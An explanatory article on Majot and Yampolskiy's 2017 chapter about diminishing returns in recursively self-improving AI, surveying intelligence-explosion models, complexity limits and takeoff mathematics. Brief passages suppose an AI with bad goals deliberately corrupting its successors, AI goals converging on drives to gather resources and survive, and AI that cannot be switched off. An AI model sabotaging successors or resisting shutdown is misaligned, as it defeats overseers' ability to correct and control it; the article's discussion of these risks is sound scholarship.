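# Majot and Yampolskiy on diminishing returns in recursively self-improving AI

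## The 2017 chapter and its claim

"Diminishing Returns and Recursive Self Improving Artificial Intelligence" is a twelve-page book chapter by Andrew Majot and Roman Yampolskiy, published in 2017. Majot and Yampolskiy ask whether an AI that improves itself would gain less from each successive round of improvement, so that its progress slows instead of accelerating out of control. They conclude that natural limits apply to self-improvement and that the danger is smaller than many people fear.

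The chapter is the seventh of fourteen in *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* (pages 141 to 152), a Springer volume on what might follow if machine intelligence overtook human intelligence and kept growing, a turning point loosely called the "technological singularity". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and founder of its Cyber Security Lab, edited the book with Victor Callaghan, James Miller and Stuart Armstrong. Most of Yampolskiy's writing on AI consists of warnings, and he and Kaj Sotala wrote two other chapters in the volume on the risks of a singularity and possible responses. He and Majot had also written a 2014 paper on using artificial pain and pleasure to make AI safer.

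This account of the chapter's argument relies on the book's foreword, in which the British cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick reports three claims. The first is that natural limits apply to self-improving AI. The second is that the gap between machine and human intelligence will widen, but that this will be less of a problem than people fear. The third is that a dangerous situation could be halted if it arose. The last two claims are about safety, and they don't follow from the first, which is about growth, without another premise about how early the limits take effect and how much time they leave.

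### The argument for an explosion

The fear that Majot and Yampolskiy set out to calm goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In an essay of the mid-1960s, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". The term still means a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level.

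Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes Good alongside two contemporaries with similar ideas. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity would build ever poorer machines, but that above that level the process could become explosive.

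Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, collects the standard figures for how long a fast takeoff would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as one that takes minutes, hours or days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, puts it at weeks or less after self-improvement becomes self-sustaining.

The prospect is frightening largely because of its speed. Toby Ord gives several reasons in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AI capabilities would probably race ahead of safety research and of society's ability to understand and respond. Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, leaving no period in which people could learn from visible harm done by moderately powerful systems. An AI developer a few months ahead of a rival would widen its lead. An AI with bad goals might also deliberately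 corrupt all of its successors. A slowdown would ease most of these worries, but hardly the last one, since an AI can also corrupt its successors slowly.

The 2017 chapter addresses a gap in Good's reasoning. If every machine can design a better one, there will be a series of ever better machines, but that doesn't establish how much better each will be. After Good, the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form, which Yampolskiy summarises. It starts with a system, AI₀, that can produce a slightly more capable system, AI₁. If the same step works every time, enough generations will produce superintelligence. Chalmers explicitly said that the proof needs an assumption, the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation.

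A made-up example shows how much depends on this assumption. If each system designs a successor that is 10% more capable, on some scale where that makes sense, ten generations multiply capability by about 2.6, and fifty by about 117. Without the assumption, every system may still design a better one, forever, but the steps can shrink so quickly that the total gain stays small. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this objection a year before the chapter, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), arguing that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a bounded amount overall.

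### Diminishing returns, with a learner who changes

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort yields a smaller improvement than the one before. Someone revising for an exam might gain 30 marks from the first ten hours of work, 10 from the next ten, and 4 from ten more.

But the student in this example is about as good at studying in the thirtieth hour as in the first. Suppose instead that every ten hours of work also made the student much better at studying. The remaining material would still be the hardest part of the course, but the student would be better equipped to learn it, so it is no longer obvious that the gain per hour must fall.

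That second student is like an AI undergoing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or designs a successor, and each version is better at making the next improvement. The next improvement may be harder to find, but the system looking for it is also more capable. Diminishing returns in the everyday sense account only for the growing difficulty. To know whether returns will diminish for this kind of AI, it isn't enough to know that most fields of research get harder or that the AI gets smarter.

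### Yampolskiy's 2015 distinction

The chapter's question bears directly on a distinction Yampolskiy had recently drawn between software that runs into diminishing returns and software that, in theory, does not. His 2015 paper sorts self-changing software into three levels.

At the lowest level, a program rewrites its own code without getting better, as computer viruses do to escape detection. The middle level is ordinary self-improvement, which is common. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds and selects candidate solutions according to a fixed measure of success. The program gets better at its task, but its basic method is unlikely to turn into a fundamentally more capable one. Often one component optimises another, so the part that finds improvements never improves. At this level, Yampolskiy wrote, "the law of diminishing returns quickly sets in". The program finds the easiest improvements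 first, and later ones become rarer and smaller.

Yampolskiy's most instructive example is a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions a machine can run and can also make that code more efficient. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can be run on its own source code. He suggests that the first pass might make the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain would be zero. He offers these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements. The first two gains multiply to about 24%, and the compiler improves little after that.

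This looks recursive, since the improved compiler carries out the next round of improvement. It stalls because the compiler becomes faster but no better at optimising. It still applies the same techniques, and once it has applied them all to itself it has nothing left to do, so feeding a program its own output is evidently not enough to sustain improvement.

Recursive self-improvement is the third level, and Yampolskiy's test for it is whether the system "gets better at getting better". An AI that buys more memory of the kind it already has fails the test, because this improves its performance but not its skill at improving itself. An AI that engineers a faster type of memory could pass. He expected hardware to contribute mainly speed, and thought the deeper improvements would have to come from new algorithms. A system at this level could repeatedly replace its whole method with a completely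 different one. He wrote that such a system would in theory escape diminishing returns and continue to make significant improvements, which would become more substantial over time. Yampolskiy kept that statement in a shorter version for a conference on general AI that summer.

This claim is partly a definition. If "truly" recursive software is software whose improvements keep growing, then software whose improvements shrink was never truly recursive, and no evidence could count against the claim. The question would then be whether such software can exist. The looser definition given above requires only that each version be better than the last at making improvements, which leaves open the more useful question of whether those improvements shrink. Under that definition, a system can be recursively self-improving and still slow down, which is the possibility the chapter's title describes. For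 example, it could become twice as good at finding improvements while they become three times as hard to find.

Yampolskiy also qualified his claims heavily in the 2015 paper. No working recursively self-improving software existed when he wrote it, and he called the idea purely theoretical. He allowed that the number of worthwhile rewrites might have an upper bound, and he said the fundamental open problem was whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one. He also distinguished an indirect form of recursive improvement, in which people and AI programs together design the next AI. Computer scientists were already doing this with ever better software tools, but he thought it did not really amount to *self*-improvement because the people involved do not get any smarter.

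### A claim at odds with its co-author's other work

Yampolskiy's other papers do not share the chapter's reassuring tone. Within weeks of the book's publication, he posted a reply to Walsh. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) treats Walsh's case for diminishing returns as the same argument as Yampolskiy's own 2015 sentence about low-hanging fruit. They are not quite the same, because the 2015 sentence was about ordinary self-improvement and Walsh was writing about AI systems that might improve themselves without end. Yampolskiy answers both by arguing that a system's discoveries might also have a growing effect on its intelligence as it improves, so "it is just as possible that returns will not be diminished". This is weak support for the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, since it gives no reason to expect growing effects. It is enough to show that we cannot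 simply assume these systems will follow the pattern of ordinary software, in which quick early gains are followed by a long tail of small ones.

Yampolskiy (2021) went further in *AI Risk Skepticism*, which catalogued arguments for dismissing the dangers of AI and briefly answered each. The catalogue includes arguments similar to all three claims in Warwick's description. One is that computational limits and the complexity of software rule out an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy replied that such limits do not matter as long as they lie above human capabilities. Another is that a gradual takeoff would leave years to prepare. He answered that nobody knows the speed and that it is prudent to be ready for the worst case. The third is that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. In response, he pointed to computer viruses, which he regards as malevolent AI of very low capability and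 which nobody can simply turn off.

These answers are a few sentences each and do not refute the chapter. The one about limits holds only if the limits are well above human ability, and Yampolskiy did not argue there that they are. Still, it shows that a reassuring conclusion would have to establish that the limits are not that high. If an AI meets diminishing returns at ten times human ability, the slowdown may matter little to people living alongside it.

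By September 2026, Yampolskiy had moved very far from the chapter's message. On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said of developing general superintelligence, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

Doubt about self-improvement predates the chapter and has lasted longer than its co-author's apparent sympathy for it. Researchers had long dismissed the belief that an AI could learn and improve itself indefinitely as the "bootstrap fallacy", and Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recorded half a century of consistent failure to build such a system. That record is only indirectly relevant to the chapter, because a process that never starts is different from one that starts and then fades. Luuk lists the chapter among the critiques of the intelligence explosion that stress diminishing returns and other limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July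 2026 survey, states that the sceptical position is not a fringe view and credits it with the strongest formal results in the literature.

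## What could make each improvement harder than the last

Yampolskiy collected most of the candidate limits in a 2015 paper, separate from his chapter with Majot. Several of them would impose a ceiling, a level of capability that self-improvement could approach but not pass. A ceiling doesn't slow progress until a system gets near it, so capability could double every month and then abruptly stop. For returns to diminish near the human level, something has to make improvements smaller or harder to make long before a system nears the ceiling.

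### Physical and mathematical ceilings

All software runs on hardware, and the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict how fast any computer, present or future, can work and how much energy it needs. But Yampolskiy gave no figures for these limits and conceded that we are "obviously far away" from running out of matter to build computers with.

Energy could become a constraint much sooner. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) assumes that energy supply limits how much effort can go into improvement, and that each extra unit of energy raises that limit by less than the one before. These would be diminishing returns to energy, though, and the model doesn't measure them.

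Individual tasks have ceilings too. Researchers have completely solved checkers, so a program that plays it perfectly can't get any better at it, though an AI that has mastered checkers can move on to something harder. Some other problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence. For others, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is right, no method can find exact answers to large cases in a practical amount of time. A cleverer method can often find a better approximate answer to these on the same machine, so Yampolskiy went too far in thinking that better answers would come only from more hardware.

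None of these limits reassured Yampolskiy much. He wrote that a system that reached them would still look superintelligent to us.

### Convergence Theory

Yampolskiy also proposed a Convergence Theory, the hypothesis that all self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence will arrive at the same software architecture, however they started. If intelligence has an upper limit, they would reach it by different routes, shrink their code to run faster, and eventually all find the smallest program with that level of ability. He expected this program to be a practical relative of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes ideal decisions but needs infinite computing power.

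From this he predicted that a single decision-maker would control everything. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the shorter conference version, he added that the systems' goals would also converge, because of basic drives to gather resources and survive. He speculated that AIs in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without contact, each knowing that the other was running the same program.

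Yampolskiy himself called the theory an intuition and listed conditions under which it fails: if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs tie for the maximum, or if systems specialise in different environments. The step from speed to small size is also questionable, because a program that stores a table of ready-made answers is longer than one that works out each answer, but often faster. Systems that seek speed could therefore settle on many different designs. Even if the theory is right, it does not establish how high the end point is or whether the last steps towards it are small.

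### The complexity argument

If an argument by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney is right, self-improvement is limited from the first rewrite. The argument uses algorithmic complexity (or Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

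In Mahoney's model, as Yampolskiy reports it, a goal is a function that gives every output a score. A recursively self-improving program P₁ writes a program P₂ that does better at the goal, P₂ writes P₃, and so on forever. Nothing comes in from outside. To reproduce the *n*th program, you therefore need only the first program and the number *n*, because you can run P₁, run the program it writes, and continue until you reach Pₙ. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. So if K stands for complexity,

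K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log *n*),

where O(log *n*) is a quantity that grows no faster than a constant multiple of the logarithm. The first program's complexity is fixed, so Yampolskiy gives the bound simply as O(log *n*). A million rewrites add roughly 20 bits, and a billion add roughly 30. He took this to imply that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

The bound is correct, but a program can become more capable without becoming more complex. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them, while the other uses the equation of a parabola. The parabola program could easily be both shorter and more accurate. Yudkowsky made the converse point in a 2008 essay,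 *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he wrote that swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would make you more complex but no better at mathematics.

Complexity also ignores running time. A short program might take a trillion years to produce a brilliant successor, so a system that already has the successor is far better off than one that has only the program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, illustrate this with the program AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess and became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so AlphaZero gained almost nothing as measured by complexity, yet it ended up with megabytes of useful information about openings, tactics and strategy.

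More computation doesn't always help like this. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what three very simple rules would do to a row of 64 cells over 48 steps. The models quickly learned everything they could about one rule, made no progress on another, and kept improving on the third as they received more computing power. The three rules are almost equally simple, so program length didn't predict how much a model could learn from them.

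Yampolskiy's paper contains an even shorter argument against self-improvement: if a program can write another program that solves a problem, it could already solve that problem itself, so writing the new program is not an improvement. But being able to produce a solver eventually is not the same as having one now. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. He accepted that a mind cut off from the world has a mathematical limit, but put that limit at the level of an unimaginably large civilisation.

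### When the system can run experiments

Mahoney's bound applies only to a closed system, a restriction he chose deliberately. In a 2008 exchange with a correspondent called Denis, he wrote that recursive self-improvement should not use any external information that was unavailable at the start. He therefore did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement.

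Once a system can collect data, reproducing version *n* requires that data as well as the first program and the number *n*. In a hypothetical case where each round brought in 1,000 bits of new information, a million rounds could add up to a billion bits, instead of the roughly 20 needed to specify *n*. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney himself estimated that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a human brain that can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge, a hundred times as much.

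Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish autonomy from isolation, since an AI working without human help could still read instruments, run experiments and submit its ideas to independent checks. They also argue that training a model to imitate its own output does not in itself improve it, because nothing in the process favours a better successor over one that is merely different.

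Some experiments depend on physical processes that take a fixed amount of time, however clever the experimenter. If each improvement needs longer experiments than the last, progress will slow for reasons unrelated to algorithmic complexity.

### Trusting and understanding a successor

A self-improving system may also need to check that its successor reasons correctly and keeps the same goal. The strictest designs require a proof. The Gödel machine, designed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites part of its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful.

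Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI system that relies on proof therefore can't prove that a successor with the same rules of reasoning will reach only true conclusions, since it would be proving the same about itself. It could do this for a successor with weaker rules, but if every generation did so, each would be able to prove less than the one before.

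That would be a real decline from version to version, but only for systems that require this kind of proof. Engineers routinely replace software with new versions they have tested but not proved sound, and an AI could do the same if it accepted some risk of mistakes.

A system may need to understand itself to keep improving itself. Yampolskiy suggested that the intelligence needed for this may grow exponentially with the system's complexity, so a system that fully understands itself could lose that understanding by improving. He called this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. It would make each improvement harder than the last, but Yampolskiy offered no evidence for the exponential rate. Improvement also doesn't always require understanding, since evolution produced the human brain without any. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*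 (2026) instead proposes a complexity threshold above which a system might be able to keep improving, whereas most self-improvement loops now level off quickly.

### Errors that build up

Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to find. Yampolskiy worried that a self-improving system would pass them on like mutations, until enough built up to make it malfunction, misjudge its successors or break down completely. The gains might then not only shrink but reverse, with a later version worse than an earlier one.

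Something similar happens when language models learn from their own output. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that forget earlier skills as they learn new ones, and models that lose rare information over successive generations. Returns can also diminish more directly. A model repeatedly solves easy problems and fails on hard ones, so the training examples it makes for itself increasingly cover what it already knows.

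Fresh evidence can counteract this, and a system may need surprisingly little of it. Zenil had earlier argued that a loop must degrade if the share of outside information falls to zero, a result that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* counts among the theoretical limits. Zenil and colleagues correct this in their revised paper. In their simple model, the original error can shrink towards zero even as the share of outside evidence does. Suppose outside evidence makes up one half of what a system learns from in the first round, one third in the second and one quarter in the third. The original error then falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting size. The calculation leaves out any new errors, so it doesn't show that real systems can manage on so little. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists how much outside evidence a system needs at minimum as an open problem.

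### Knowing whether a new version is better

An AI cannot build on an improvement unless it can recognise it. Yampolskiy asked how an AI should compare a version of itself that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and claimed that every change trades a gain in one area for a loss in another. This isn't always true, since a program that gives the same answers in half the time is better. But recognising improvements in general intelligence is a serious problem, because the AI would have to test for abilities above its own.

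Rice's theorem adds a formal obstacle. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. Yampolskiy noted that this is a problem for blind searches through all possible programs but need not apply to programs designed for a purpose. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that an AI can improve on the tests it observes but can't certify its own or a successor's general ability on tasks it has never seen, so it would have to act on evidence, as human engineers do.

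Small improvements can take a lot of testing to confirm. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. In the example given, the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950. Even this is weak evidence, because if there are no draws, a new version that is only as good as the old one will do at least that well about one time in six. With 40,000 games and the same percentage margin, the chance falls to about one in forty.

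An improvement half as large generally takes four times as many games to detect. So when gains shrink for any other reason, testing makes the slowdown worse, because smaller gains take longer to confirm. Turchin also expected more complex systems to need exponentially more testing for hidden faults, which could offset exponential growth in their power.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an automated system that spent several weeks improving the training of a language model. The system detected that candidates were setting records on its internal measure without doing better on an outside test, and began treating such records as a warning. Judging research ideas is harder. When researchers gave twelve leading models 1,099 research proposals to assess, the assessments were consistently too optimistic. The difficulty of measuring improvement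 is therefore one of the more plausible reasons for returns to fall early, especially where no trustworthy test is easy to run.

### Turchin's reply

Turchin accepted that returns diminish, but only within each kind of improvement. An AI can improve its hardware, learning, code and goal system, and organise many copies of itself to work together. He counted about 30 sublevels of improvement. If each yields only a twofold gain before it levels off, and the gains multiply, the total gain is 2³⁰, or about a billionfold. This assumes that recursion adds nothing, so he concluded that self-improvement could produce a mild form of superintelligence even without recursion.

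In an example with invented numbers, an AI improves on four levels at once and gains 50% on each in the first round, 20% in the second and 5% in the third.

| Round | Gain on one level | Combined gain on four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 1.9 times | 12.8 times |

The AI ends up almost 13 times as capable instead of about twice as capable. But the combined gains also shrink from round to round, and if progress on every level stops, so does overall progress. Turchin's reply is a reason to expect the slowdown at a much higher level of capability, but the slowdown still comes unless the AI keeps finding new levels.

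His evidence that gains multiply comes from computer chess. Adding processors helps less and less, but he reports that also making them faster multiplies the two effects. Both are hardware improvements, so the chess result is weak support for multiplying gains across 30 very different sublevels. He also admits that his estimates rest on an informal definition of intelligence, which leaves it unclear what a billionfold gain would mean.

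Gains may also fail to multiply. If research has four equally long stages and the AI makes each one twice as fast, the whole process becomes twice as fast, not sixteen times as fast. Gains are most likely to multiply when one improvement helps with everything the others do, as when a faster chip speeds up every program that runs on it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows that only part of a potential gain may survive the development and deployment of a successor.

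## When falling returns stop an explosion and when they only slow it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the contest between an AI's ability and the difficulty of improving it into an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gave no units for either. The equation therefore can't predict when anything will happen, but it is useful for comparing assumptions.

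Suppose the AI does all the research on itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered recalcitrance that falls as the AI improves. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works this out for a recalcitrance of 1/*I*, which makes the rate of improvement *I*². Benthall instead let recalcitrance rise with intelligence. If the two rise in proportion, they cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

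All of these are versions of d*I*/d*t* = *I*^p, where d*I*/d*t* is the speed at which intelligence rises and the power p depends on recalcitrance. Here is what happens if *I* starts at 1:

| Recalcitrance | p | *I* at t = 10 | *I* at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I* | 2 | infinite at t = 1 | – |
| constant | 1 | about 22,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| √*I* | 1/2 | 36 | 2,601 |
| *I* | 0 | 11 | 101 |
| *I*² | −1 | 4.6 | 14.2 |

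In the first row, intelligence is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1. Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to literally become infinite, since something would stop the real process first.

Recalcitrance rises in the last three rows, so returns diminish. With p = 1/2, intelligence is (1 + t/2)². It still gains more in each unit of time than in the one before, but its percentage growth rate falls from 100% at the start to about 17% at t = 10. A thousandfold gain takes until about t = 61, compared with about t = 7 if recalcitrance is constant. Intelligence still eventually passes any given level, even in the bottom row.

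The computer scientist Edward Felten proposed a slower case in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than 30 years, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs had improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen almost linearly. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like this, so that the speed of improvement depended only on the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, "barely more than linear". From T = 1,000 to T = 1,000,000, it would multiply by 2,000, compared with 1,000 for linear growth and nearly a million for the p = 1/2 case.

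Felten found this very plausible for machine design but said we can't know for sure. The chess record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ord points out, Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 1,000 points means winning odds of about 316 to 1. The same chess programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess programs also don't design their successors, so neither scale measures how much a better designer would speed up the next design.

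### Ceilings

Toby Walsh's example of diminishing returns has a true ceiling. If an AI starts at 1 and each generation adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which never passes 2. After ten generations it has reached 1.999, and another thousand would add almost nothing.

The height of such a ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is a fraction k of the last, the total approaches 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. The ceiling is 10 times the first gain when k = 0.9 and 100 times when k = 0.99. Walsh's argument shows that endless self-improvement can have a limit, but gives no reason to expect a low one.

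Gains can also shrink forever without producing a ceiling. In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy used the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit and passes Walsh's ceiling of 2 at the fourth term. The argument also appears in the journal version of July 2018, which *AI and the Singularity* (2018) reprints. It shows that diminishing returns alone don't imply a ceiling. But the harmonic series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so an AI whose gains followed it would hardly explode unless its generations became extremely short.

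### The returns parameter

Bostrom's quantities are hard to measure. Economists have a more practical model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it uses the level of software, A, meaning how much useful work a given computer can do with it, and the research effort that goes into improving that software, R. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

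R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If β is above zero, returns diminish.

While people do the research, AI software efficiency, A, grows at a steady percentage rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, where R is research effort. Each doubling of research effort then doubles software efficiency λ/β times. This ratio is the returns parameter, r.

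Now suppose AI systems take over the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ · A^(−β), or

A^(λ − β).

The percentage growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1. The result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because of better software alone. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

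When β is 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 6.9 |
| First ten together | 363 (30 years) | 70 (under 6 years) |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years.

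Improvements get harder to find whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. With r = 1.2, achieving the next doubling as quickly as the last takes 1.8 times as much research effort, but the AI now supplies twice as much. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much, so twice as much is not enough. An explosion is therefore possible despite diminishing returns, provided that the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

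The r = 1.2 column is somewhat artificial, because with β = 1 it requires λ = 1.2, which means that doubling research effort more than doubles the speed of progress. Values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 would be more realistic. They give the same r, but each doubling time is only 7% shorter than the last, instead of 13%, so r determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply.

The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and the months it can take to train a new system. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats these as the two main obstacles to an explosion, though it argues that more efficient software could ease both.

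### Yudkowsky's case for sustained returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that an AI could keep getting high returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or using its thinking to improve its ability to think. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to k new ones. When k was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, like Walsh's series, in which k is 1/2. Once k passed 1, the level kept climbing.

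Yudkowsky also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gains only log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000, the first gain is 6.908. Putting that gain back in as extra work raises the total only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Felten's equation also contains a logarithm, but it allows improvement without limit because the logarithm sets the speed of improvement rather than the total.

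Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence needed exponentially more effort, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken much longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He also argued that human history is a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve. People have built on agriculture, science and computing, but they have not been able to use these advances to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their brains run, while an AI could do the equivalent of all three.

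The evolutionary evidence counts against the idea that returns collapse well below the human level, but it reveals little about returns above that level. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a fuller analysis led to roughly the same conclusion. Natural selection is also a blind search, so an engineer might find different steps hard. The comparison with human history is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than people have, but it doesn't show that r is above 1, because an AI with full access to its own algorithms might still find few worthwhile changes to make.

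Fermi's reactor also shows why the time between generations matters. With a k of 1.0006, its neutron level took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

### How long each generation takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system can't help design its successor until it exists. In a 2026 paper for Forethought, Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. The generation time determines whether growth can be "singular", meaning it reaches infinity at a definite date, as in the p = 2 case.

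Suppose an AI improves only at the end of each generation, by adding *I*² to *I*. Starting from 1, *I* grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five generations it is above three million. This is faster than exponential growth, but *I* is still finite after every generation, so if each generation takes six months, it never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that growth in such a model can be singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years, which also doubles their own speed. The next doubling then takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

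Growth can be singular only if the generations shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, the total is infinite, because this is Yampolskiy's harmonic series again, and growth can't be singular however large the gains are. But if the generation times shrink only slightly faster than this, gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough for singular growth. Ord concludes that singular growth depends much more on shortening the generations than on increasing what each one achieves.

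Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can approach zero. Developing a new way to print computer chips can take decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the whole, and the gains would probably soon run out. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over the research, become exponential at a much faster rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling.

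This makes an explosion in the strict mathematical sense less likely, but that is little comfort to people living through the earlier stages. It also makes a slowdown hard to predict. We can't tell from returns measured over a limited period whether growth will be singular, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has yet reached.

### Whether slower growth is safe

Benthall inferred "much less catastrophic AI risk" directly from linear growth. Like the 2017 chapter's reassurance, this inference holds only if the slowdown comes before AI becomes dangerous or lasts long enough for people to act.

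An r below 1 does not by itself mean that a large gain will take a long time, because r does not determine how fast the process starts. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month instead of twelve, the thousandfold gain in the table takes about 30 months. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the same gain takes about 70 months. A fast start is a serious possibility, since Forethought expects that soon after AI can do the whole job of a researcher, AI companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

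These are gains in efficiency, so a thousandfold gain could mean a thousand times as many AI researchers without any of them being cleverer. That would still greatly speed up research, though it may be less alarming than a thousandfold rise in intelligence. Ord gives a simpler example in which AI makes progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, and each year brings a decade's worth of advances.

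Slower progress helps only if people can use the extra time. If each step took several years, they could test systems, repair safeguards and change laws. But many policies that governments might use to slow AI development rely on monitoring computing hardware, so they could miss progress that comes from software alone.

A ceiling on AI's abilities helps only if it is low, and Walsh did not argue that AI would stay near the human level. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years even without runaway growth, and called for immediate planning for its effects on work and war.

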